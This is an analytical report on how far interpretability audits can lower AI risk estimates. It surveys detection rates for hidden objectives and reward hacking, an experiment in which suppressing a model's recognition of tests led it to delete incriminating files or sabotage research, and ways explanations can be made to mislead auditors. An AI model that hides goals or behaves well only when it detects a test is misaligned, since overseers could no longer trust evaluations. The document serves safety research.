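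The results also depend on the investigator. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by writing code to fit the tests, the autoencoder produced features about the input and output format of programming competitions. This was a strong clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better investigator would get more from the same tool, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is far behind the models of late 2026. A detection rate therefore describes the whole audit, including the investigator, and an assessor cannot apply it to another audit just because it uses the same tool.

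### Turning activations into text

Most tools for looking inside a model produce lists of features or numbers that someone has to interpret, but newer methods produce sentences. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates one such method, called an activation oracle, on a model trained to play the word game Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle received the model's activations and named both the model's goal and the secret word, "tree".

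*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can answer correctly by reconstructing the text surrounding an activation and answering from that text. Its success would then be no evidence that it had found anything a reader of the conversation couldn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that oracles they trained themselves confidently made things up, and that rewording a question could shift the score by about 10%.

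The natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations without needing questions about them. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The two copies train together only to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, so the second copy would do badly if the text left out something important. The finished systems recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

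The team edited the texts to check whether they were related to what the model did next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the text suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted the edited text back into an activation and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme accordingly. In another test, the model's instructions included a reward for even numbers, and it gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text made odd answers more common.

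The texts also contain many false statements. When a passage concerned Korean historical records, one text named a source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more often right than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more often true. The team could check these claims against the passage, but had no such check for claims about what the model is computing, so the error rate of those claims is unknown.

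The team also tried the method on the model with the Oxford biases. The agents could now find the hidden objective without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The technology site Noqta gives their success rate as 12 to 15%, compared with under 3% for the baselines. Even with no false alarms, a clean audit with a 15% detection rate would lower a 5% probability of a hidden objective only to 4.3%. The choice of network layer also mattered, because an autoencoder that read a later layer picked up individual biases but never the connecting idea of a reward model.

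### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to suppress a model's recognition of tests and see whether it then behaves worse. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic tried this because, over the course of training, internal features for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" had come to respond more strongly to scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving.

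The researchers suppressed these features, along with other patterns they had found by comparing the model's activations on contrasting prompts. In one scenario, the model could delete incriminating files just before an inspection. It normally refused, without mentioning a test, but it deleted the files when the researchers suppressed one pattern.

The effect varied between sets of scenarios. On 50 prompts that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, it always remarked that it was being tested and never misbehaved. With that recognition suppressed, it misbehaved in one or a few of the 50. On scenarios about financial crime, suppression produced no misbehaviour. Suppression had a much larger effect on an earlier version of the model, from before the end of training. Even with suppression, the final version misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate on the sabotage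 prompts was over 40%.

These results could widen a risk estimate. No failures in 50 tests gives a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate in such scenarios. If the suppressed model failed twice in 50, its upper bound would be about 12%. An assessor who thinks the suppressed model is a better guide to real use should therefore raise the bound from 6% to 12%, but would have kept it at 6% without looking inside the model.

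It is uncertain whether the suppressed model is a better guide. Steering may have impaired its reasoning, and the suppressed patterns may have included some of its ethical behaviour as well as its recognition of tests. There is some evidence against both explanations. The prompts that the researchers used to find the patterns did not mention good or bad conduct, and in a related set of longer audits, the strongest effects were much larger than those of suppressing random features by the same amount. Anthropic also found that the features predicted misbehaviour in the unaltered earlier version, but only weakly.

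The company concluded that the model behaved well partly, but not entirely, because it recognised tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that this recognition partly explained its low rates of deception. Anthropic says the newer Claude Sonnet 5 appears largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use internally, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

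Natural language autoencoders can detect when a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied them to Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. In 10 of these, more than 5% of the transcripts contained internal signs of recognising a test, and in 7 of those 10 the model never said so. Only two of 50 transcripts of real coding work contained such signs, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The signs became more common when the researchers steered the model towards recognising tests, and generally less common when they made the prompts more realistic.

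This shows that the measure moves in the right direction, but not that its size is right. The team examined 50 words or word fragments per transcript and counted the transcript if any one showed recognition. In a blackmail scenario, the method missed some cases in which the model openly said it suspected a test. An assessor therefore can't use these percentages as the share of tests to discard when calculating an upper bound. But they do show that discarding only the tests a model remarks on would leave too many in.

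### Finding a flaw and finding none

An alarm multiplies the odds of a flaw by D/F. With a 70% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate, it raises the probability of a flaw from 5% to 27%. The auditor can then investigate the alarm by trying to reproduce the behaviour or looking for its cause. If these checks reduce the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 and keep all the true alarms, the probability rises to 97%. If the same audit raised no alarm, it could reduce the odds only to 30% of their starting value, even if its false alarm rate were zero.

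Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's texts suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. Their finding rests on the training data, so it would stand even if the texts were wrong about much else. The auditor of a clean model has no comparable lead to follow up. If the texts mention nothing unusual, their unreliability matters a great deal.

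Unreliable methods can therefore still help find flaws. Developers can use these methods to improve a model, which lowers the true risk. But if an audit with a low detection rate finds nothing, that gives little reason to lower the risk estimate.

### Nanda and Amodei on reliability

Two essays from spring 2025 differ on how reliable such audits could become. Amodei hopes for something like a brain scan for AI, with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including deception. He argues that behaviour is an unreliable guide to deception because a deceptive model would distort it, and he compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He announced that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and said he would bet strongly on reaching a reliable scan within five to ten years.

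Neel Nanda replied in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that he had once held this view. He accepts that a sophisticated deceiver could fake good behaviour, but thinks that people who make this argument judge internal methods less strictly than behavioural ones. The tools introduce errors of their own, and it is very hard to show that a model has no mechanism for deception, because an auditor who finds none may have missed it. Nobody knows whether understanding 90% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. He doubts that any current approach will be highly reliable against an AI much more capable than people, though he doesn't rule out breakthroughs, perhaps by AI researchers. He recommends combining many imperfect methods, and values interpretability because its errors may differ from those of behavioural tests.

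Much of the disagreement is about the size of D. "Most model problems" could mean a detection rate of 70% or 90%, while Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Both views could be right. A scan with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate would be much better than anything in these experiments. A clean result from it would lower a 5% probability of a flaw to about 0.6%, which is a substantial reduction but far too small to support a claim of one in a million. To demonstrate a 99.9% detection rate, a scan would have to catch about 3,000 comparable flaws without a miss.

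One reader of Nanda's essay objected that experiments with planted flaws may understate the value of looking inside a model. Companies put far more effort into how a commercial model talks than researchers put into how a test model does, so the commercial model's outputs may be less revealing and its internals more useful. Sheshadri and colleagues, however, note that the narrow training used to plant a flaw changes a small and readable part of the network, which may make planted flaws easier to find from the inside than flaws that develop on their own. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

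Nanda's later statements are consistent with the essay. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and doesn't expect anything else to either. That December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would work on problems where it could measure progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the change, Nanda (2025) drew on the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

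Amodei's target date is now close, and the audits published so far fall well short of his goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic recommend their newest method, natural language autoencoders, for generating hypotheses that auditors should then confirm by other means. This is closer to Nanda's mixture of methods than to a scan that could clear a model by itself.

### When a finding earns credit

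An explanation of a model's internals should narrow a bound only if it led to a prediction that could have failed. If a false explanation would fit the observations as well as a true one, the fit doesn't change the odds that the explanation is true. The Llama feature that tracked the reward-model biases is weak evidence by this standard, because researchers who already knew the answer picked it from the 20 most active features. By contrast, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first predicted that more realistic prompts would reduce the internal signs of recognising a test, and then checked. If a true explanation always passes a check and a false one passes one time in 20, passing multiplies the odds that the explanation is true by 20.

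For a clean audit, the developer also needs a measured detection rate and false alarm rate. Both should come from the same audit procedure, run by investigators who don't know the answer, on flaws like the ones the assessor is worried about. AuditBench shows how much the last requirement matters. The average detection rate across all tools fell from 51.3% on the easiest models to 22.2% on the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. An assessor who doesn't know which group a real flaw would resemble should use the lower rate to calculate an upper bound.

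The assessor also needs to know what the explanation leaves out. An autoencoder that recovers 70% of the variation in one layer's activations leaves the other 30% unexplained and tells the assessor nothing about the other layers. The chance of missing a flaw could be higher or lower than 30%, since a flaw might take up a tiny part of the unexplained variation or show up clearly in the part that the method recovers. Only tests with planted flaws can show how the share of a model that a method explains relates to the share of flaws that it finds, and the developer should plant some flaws where the method is weakest.

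Finally, the finding has to be relevant to the harm in question. The reviewer in the earlier example gave a safety argument a 5% chance of being unsound and put the risk of catastrophe at 1% if it was. Suppose that only 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a possible hidden objective, and that the other 3 come from ordinary errors that an audit for hidden objectives would not detect. After a clean audit with a 70% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate, the chance of a hidden objective falls from 2% to about 0.7%, but the total chance that the argument is unsound falls only from 5% to 3.7%. The overall risk falls from about 5 in 10,000 to 3.7 in 10,000. If the reviewer had applied the audit result to the whole 5%, the estimate would have been 1.7 in 10,000, less than half the correct figure.

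## Experiments in which convincing explanations were wrong

A reviewer who lowers a risk estimate because of an explanation needs to know how often convincing explanations are wrong. Since 2018, researchers have checked popular interpretability methods by applying them to networks that have learned nothing, or by looking for a second explanation that fits equally well. Several methods that did well on the usual measures failed these checks.

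### Heat maps and neuron labels

A saliency map is a heat map meant to show which parts of an image most affected a classifier's answer. If a network labels a photo "bird" and the map highlights the bird, the network seems to be using the right evidence. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, either throughout the network or in a single layer, and drew the maps again. A network's weights hold everything it learned in training, so randomising them should change any map that explains its answers.

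*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the attribution maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two methods that had scored well on other measures, did not depend on the network's weights. This failure is easy to miss when a photo shows a single object, such as a bird, because a method that only traces outlines will highlight the object whatever the network has learned.

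*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of this check depends on the task. The test images contained several objects, and each network learned to respond to only one of them, such as a digit or a shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for the trained network looked clearly different from those for a random network. Since the same method can fail the check on one task and pass it on another, a reviewer needs a result for the task in question.

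Researchers often label a neuron in a language model by reading the sentences that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for BERT, Google's 2018 language model, using several collections of text. Neuron 221 seemed to stand for something different in each of three collections. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) puts the average at 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections. Each label fitted the text it was based on, and the researchers found the problem only when they looked at other text.

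### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label. Researchers therefore have a language model write a description of each feature from passages in which it is active. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score. Because the score depends on new passages, it is a harder test than reading the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly.

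Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether features from an untrained network would also pass an automated interpretability test. They took Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. In the largest model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one, but in small models the trained version scored better.

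The random networks' features were mostly active on one word or a few. A random network still responds consistently to a given word, so "active on the word *often*" can be a correct description of one of its features. To remove that consistency, the team fed a trained model a fresh random input for every occurrence of a word, and the interpretability scores fell almost to chance. The scores seem to have reflected patterns in the text as much as anything a network had learned. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract, but the scores did not capture this.

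Passing such a test is weak evidence that a model uses a feature. Suppose 90% of the features a model uses would pass, and 80% of features from a random network would pass too. A feature with a 50% chance of being used by the model before the test has only a 53% chance after passing.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. Each autoencoder feature has a direction in the language model's activation space and a pattern of inputs that activate it. One version kept random directions throughout training, and another kept random activation patterns. A third could adjust its directions only within a limited angle of their random starting points.

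These handicapped autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out concepts such as the sentiment of a review. An intervention test also failed to distinguish the nearly random features from trained ones, with scores of 0.73 and 0.72. In that test, researchers change some features so that the model places Paris in Japan, then check that it still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

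The comparison is less damaging than it first appears, because the version that produced the closest matches could adjust its directions. It could turn each one by up to 37 degrees, enough to give a random direction a similarity of about 0.6 to any chosen target (1 means identical), so it had a lot of room to learn. With entirely random directions, the intervention score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Training therefore improves the features, but by much less than someone who saw only the score of 0.72 would think.

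A second experiment by the same team, more worrying for a risk estimate, used artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, so the team could count how many each autoencoder found. Four leading designs recovered about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three found only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were the most frequent ones. A harm that occurs once in a million uses may well depend on a feature that is rarely active. Real activations have structure that the artificial ones lacked, so these percentages may not carry over to language models. The experiment still shows that an autoencoder can recover most of the variation and miss most of the features.

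In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain where activity seemed to track the people's emotions, because it made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with a version of BERT whose weights are random. The random network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe trained on the activations also predicted this better than chance.

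A standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations, but not effects that are much larger than chance and no larger than a random network produces. For these, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. Twenty copies are enough for the conventional 5% significance level, because if the original were no different from the copies, it would show a larger effect than all 20 only one time in 21. Many of these comparisons need no retraining and little computation, so a reviewer could reasonably expect a developer to include them.

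### Several explanations that fit equally well

An explanation that beats a random baseline may still be one of many that fit a trained network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. They then paired each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in the other. In the largest model they tested, Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a close match, compared with 42% in a much smaller model. When they trained nine autoencoders on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

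Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the nearest feature in the other autoencoder was unrelated. An auditor who relies on a single autoencoder may miss something another would have revealed. Suppose the feature that would expose a hidden flaw appears in 30% of training runs. There is a 70% chance that one autoencoder lacks it, and a 17% chance that five trained independently all lack it.

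*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes these differences look less serious. The paper found that the features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the model's output. The unstable features matter little individually, and together they reflect a reproducible structure that each autoencoder divides up differently. This is more reassuring about the model's typical behaviour than about hidden triggers, because the unstable features mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text, and a secret phrase that makes a model misbehave could be such a pattern.

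Circuits have the same problem. Researchers who claim to have found a circuit usually show that this part of the network reproduces the behaviour by itself. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks so small that they could check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true but not both, or it could look separately for the first input without the second and the second without the first.

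Many different circuits in this network reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and single circuits had several valid interpretations. The team also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that might carry them out. For each algorithm, they found several places where changing the internal values always changed the output as that algorithm predicted.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, since a researcher might only want to predict or control the network. For XOR, the choice of explanation doesn't affect predictions of the output, because there are only four inputs and every explanation gets them right. In a language model, two explanations could make the same predictions for every tested prompt but different ones for untested prompts, which are the reviewer's main concern. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* advises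 researchers to report all the explanations that fit, instead of picking one. A cautious reviewer could then base the upper bound on whichever explanation predicts the most harm.

Further interventions can rule out some of the rival explanations, but they can also mislead. In patching, a researcher copies part of a model's activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes as expected. Makelov and colleagues found in 2023 that the output can change as expected because the copied activations switch on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Researchers can also miss the role of a component that normally produces a behaviour, because other components may compensate when it is removed.

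### Explanations designed to mislead

Someone who wants to hide how a model works can also make its explanations misleading on purpose. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods for explaining a single decision, such as the refusal of a loan. They make many altered copies of the application, record the model's answer to each, and fit a simple formula to the answers. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built classifiers that could tell real cases from altered copies. These classifiers could discriminate by race in real cases and apply a harmless rule to the copies, so the explanation described only the harmless rule. A model that recognises tests can defeat them in the same way, by behaving differently when it is tested.

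In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues demonstrated what they called fairwashing. They searched for simple sets of rules that agreed with an unfair model in most cases but looked fairer than the model was. A company could publish such rules as an explanation of its decisions, and anyone who checked them against a random sample of those decisions would find that they usually matched.

High average agreement is even less useful for assessing rare harms. If a model causes serious harm once in a million uses, an explanation that leaves out the cause can still agree with the model 99.9999% of the time. To catch the omission, a reviewer has to search for the cases where the two disagree most, or get a bound that covers the worst case, which compact proofs provide for very small networks.

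Without help, people are not good at noticing what an explanation leaves out. In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), participants judged whether they would trust a model that used race and gender to make bail decisions. Those who saw an explanation that closely matched the model's decisions but cited acceptable factors instead of race and gender were much more likely to trust it. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that people were more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations when it explained them, whether or not the recommendations were correct. In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), people who could see how a simple model of apartment prices worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes than people who couldn't.

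The participants in these studies were not specialists reviewing a safety case. Specialists would have more time and might be harder to mislead, but their ability to spot false explanations should be tested before anyone relies on it, for example by including some among those they review. Without such a test, a reviewer's feeling of having understood a model is poor evidence that the explanation is right.

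### When researchers change the unit of explanation

What an explanation means also depends on which parts of the network it describes, and researchers' views on this have changed quickly. They turned from single neurons to sparse autoencoders partly because of examples like a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Nick Cammarata now thinks this neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share.

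In the same essay, Cammarata says that a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, even by its most generous measure. His current estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main function comes from a different model, better tools and a different definition, so the two figures can't be compared directly as a measure of progress. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch.

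Cammarata's colleagues have since tested the idea harder. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one open model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. From a description alone, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A wrong description would probably have failed these tests, so passing them is much better evidence for a description than merely fitting the sentences that activate the neuron most.

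These tests still measure average fit. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the second model misjudges 5% of the passages where it is active and 5% of those where it is not. The model would flag about 51 passages in every 1,000, and about 50 of them would be false alarms. The 2.9% rise in error is also an average over ordinary text, so a rare harmful behaviour might depend on activations that the team switched off.

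inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each had to keep to stay within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, an explanation of one word of output could therefore involve far more parts in a large model than in a small one. The post has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure.

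Shone and Dunlap study what each neuron adds to a model's output. They describe a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the text that activates this neuron does not mention "John". The description may fit the neuron's inputs well, but it would not help a reviewer predict the neuron's effect. Shone and Dunlap also found that when a model recalls a fact, many neurons contribute, and most of them represent something related to that fact.

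These changes affect any risk estimate that a reviewer has already lowered because of sparse autoencoder features. The reduction can stand if it is based on a measured rate of finding planted flaws, because that rate doesn't depend on whether the features are the true parts of the model. But the reviewer should withdraw it if it is based on a claim that the developer listed the model's features and found none that were dangerous. The autoencoder may have missed most of the rare features, and another training run would have produced a different list. Reviewers should be equally cautious about a list of labelled neurons, since researchers could change their minds about neurons again.

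### The case for using flawed methods

Most critics of these methods don't want researchers to abandon them. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not autoencoders themselves. Paulo and Belrose regard an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, so long as nobody takes them for a complete list of what the model uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements, because researchers can use other methods to test the resulting hypotheses later.

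A tool that is sometimes wrong about a model's internals may still be worth using if outputs and written reasoning become less informative, because it may add something a reviewer can't get elsewhere. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break models down completely into understandable parts and towards research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading what they write.

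Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons with other tools on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who had relied on one of those methods to claim a lower risk of cyberattacks would have to raise that risk estimate.

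## The record of other fields that charge for ignorance

Other fields already make safety judgements stricter when knowledge is lacking, as AI regulators could. Structural engineers who have inspected little of an old building assume it is weaker than their measurements indicate. NASA safety specialists recommend adding to the calculated risk of a new spacecraft, and toxicologists usually divide a dose that is harmless to rats by 100 before applying it to people. All three fields have rules for reducing these adjustments, and researchers have examined whether the adjustments are the right size.

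### Old buildings in earthquake zones

Part 3 of Eurocode 8, a European standard from 2005, covers the assessment of existing buildings in earthquake zones. An engineer assessing an old building often doesn't know how strong its concrete is or how much steel is inside it. The standard defines three levels of knowledge, based on what the engineer knows about the building's geometry, construction details (such as the arrangement of the steel bars) and materials. Each level has a confidence factor, and the engineer divides the measured average strength of a material by that factor.

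The table shows the result for concrete with a measured average strength of 20 megapascals (MPa). The standard requires at least 1, 2 or 3 material tests per storey for each type of main structural member. The last column assumes three storeys with beams and columns.

| Knowledge level | Confidence factor | Strength the engineer may assume | Minimum tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1.35 | 14.8 MPa | 6 |
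| Normal | 1.20 | 16.7 MPa | 12 |
| Full | 1.00 | 20.0 MPa | 18 |

If the building needs 16 MPa concrete to pass, it fails at the limited level and passes at the normal one. The owner can therefore pay for either more inspection or strengthening.

Romão, Guedes and colleagues (2008), in *Adequacy of the EC8-Part 3 Proposed Confidence Factors*, checked whether the factors are large enough. They asked how far the average of a few tests might overestimate the true average strength. Let V be the variation in strength from place to place, as a share of the average, and n the number of tests. If strength follows a bell-shaped curve, the factor needed is

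1 + z × V / √n

where z depends on the confidence required. It is about 1.64 for 95% confidence, 1.28 for 90% and 0.67 for 75%. The team assumed a variation of 20%, which is high for ordinary concrete, and the fewest tests the standard could allow for one grade of concrete, which are one, two and three at the three levels. The formula gave 1.33, 1.18 and 1.08.

The first two results are close to the official factors, but the third is well above 1.00. Even 30 tests would not bring it down to 1.00, because a sample never determines an average exactly. Romão and colleagues suggest a factor of about 1.10 for full knowledge.

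Their support for the other two factors is weaker than it looks. They required 95% confidence at the limited level, 90% at the normal level and only 75% at the full level, because they reasoned that uncertainty falls as knowledge grows. But the formula already accounts for that through the number of tests. They had also started with 85% for the normal level and raised it to 90% when they saw that the result still agreed with the standard. If they had required 95% throughout, the factors would have been 1.33, 1.23 and 1.19. Going from one test to three would then remove less than half of the margin above 1, whereas the standard removes all of it.

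*Second generation Eurocode 8 Part 3* (Franchin, 2021) calls the original factors "judgemental"; they did not come from a calculation of this kind. It also describes two further problems. The weakest of the three kinds of knowledge determined the level for the whole building, and the factor reduced only the strength of the materials. An engineer who had tested the concrete thoroughly but knew little about the steel bars still had to assume a reduced strength for the concrete.

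The second generation of *Eurocode 8* Part 3, published in September 2025, has three knowledge levels each for geometry, details and materials. That makes 27 combinations, but Franchin explains that one kind of knowledge usually dominates each formula, so the drafters could reduce the 27 factors to three. For a concrete column whose steel bars overlap only over a short length, knowledge of details dominates, and the factors in the version he presented were 1.67, 1.62 and 1.57. Engineers can also do a preliminary analysis to find out where in the building more information would matter most.

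These factors are higher than the old ones and fall much less as engineers learn more about the building. The two sets are not directly comparable, because the new ones apply to how far the column can bend before it fails, not to the strength of its concrete. The new ones also cover errors in the engineers' formulas, which inspecting a building does not reduce. Franchin compares two formulas for bending with laboratory tests and finds that their errors have spreads of 35% and 42%. Suppose a formula's error has a spread of 40%, and ignorance of the building adds an independent 20%. The combined spread is √(0.40² + 0.20²), or about 45%. Perfect knowledge of the building would reduce it only to 40%.

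The new structure is more logical than the old one, but the drafters had not calibrated it on collapsed buildings. Franchin says they provisionally chose the factors to match the resistance that the 2005 standard implied, so the earlier judgements still influenced the numbers.

Giusto, Cattari and Lagomarsino (2023), in *A risk-based definition of the confidence factor*, tested the factors on simulations of a masonry building based on a school in Visso that was damaged in the central Italian earthquakes of 2016 and 2017. For each knowledge level, they generated 100 versions of the building with randomly varied properties and calculated how strong an earthquake it could be relied on to withstand. The Italian building code, with factors of 1.35, 1.20 and 1.00, gave too high an answer in several cases, especially at the middle level. A draft of the new Eurocode almost always gave a safe answer,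 but its factors for this building were 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7, so an owner who paid for a thorough investigation would have gained little.

Giusto and colleagues propose calculating the factor separately for each building. The engineer varies each unknown property to see how much it changes the answer, and then investigates the properties that matter most. The factor depends on β, the spread that remains in the answer (on a logarithmic scale), and on k, which describes how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they become stronger:

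factor = e^(kβ²/2)

If k is 3, a spread of 0.4 gives a factor of 1.27, and a spread of 0.2 gives 1.06. Learning about a property that hardly affects the answer leaves the factor almost unchanged, however much work the investigation took.

### New spacecraft

NASA estimates the danger of a spacecraft with a probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the ways the craft could fail, estimate the probability of each, and combine the probabilities. The total is too low if they missed a possible failure or underestimated the probability of one they listed. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett used the history of several technologies to estimate how much risk such assessments miss.

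One analysis of the Space Shuttle started from a later NASA model that included the lessons of its two fatal accidents, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. It removed those lessons to estimate what a detailed assessment would have concluded earlier. Just before the 25th flight, which ended in the Challenger accident, the true risk was about five times what such an assessment would have given. Before the 87th flight, it was about three times. Both accidents had causes that engineers already knew about but had underestimated. The rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter.

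Among 19 rocket families that first flew between 1957 and 1998, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely explain that risk assessments underestimate early failures because they usually describe a mature rocket, whose makers have already found and removed many of its faults.

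Nuclear reactors show a similar gap. The first full risk assessment of American reactors, published in 1975, predicted that a core would melt once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for a combined 15,080 years and had three such accidents. That is about one in 5,000 years, or four times the predicted rate. But with only three accidents, the 95% range for that ratio runs from about 0.8 to 12.

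From this evidence Benjamin and colleagues derived recommended margins, which are multiples of the known risk to add to it.

| Margin to add | When it applies | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk now level | Shuttle and three rocket families |
| 1 × known risk | Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ranked above cost and schedule | Delta rockets |
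| 2 × known risk | Moderate time pressure with cost and schedule ranked equal to safety, or new technology under significant time pressure with safety ranked first | Atlas rockets; Shuttle, if it had been run as it was after Columbia |
| 4 × known risk | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule ranked at least equal to safety | Shuttle |
| Up to 9 × known risk | Technology well beyond existing knowledge, extreme time pressure, safety ranked clearly lower | Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets |

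Suppose NASA will accept at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew of a new spacecraft, and the recommended margin is four times the known risk. The known risk and the margin then add up to five times the known risk, so the known risk can be no higher than 1 in 500.

Much of the table concerns the organisation that builds the system. Two companies with identical rockets could receive different margins because one was more rushed. Benjamin and colleagues make the margin proportional to the known risk because they think measures against known dangers often reduce unknown ones too. After Columbia, for example, astronauts began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and the inspections also revealed damage from meteoroids. Benjamin and colleagues accept that the argument fails if a measure is specific to one danger.

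Little evidence supports the margins, since each level depends mainly on one or two programmes. None of the early rocket programmes had a risk assessment, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the known risk from later failures. Other researchers had already obtained significantly different early failure rates from the same launch data. Benjamin and colleagues found almost no extra risk at the start for Delta, yet they recommend doubling the estimated risk of similar systems. The table reasonably summarises past experience, but nobody has shown that it predicts the early failures of new systems.

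### What the Shuttle's numbers show about margins

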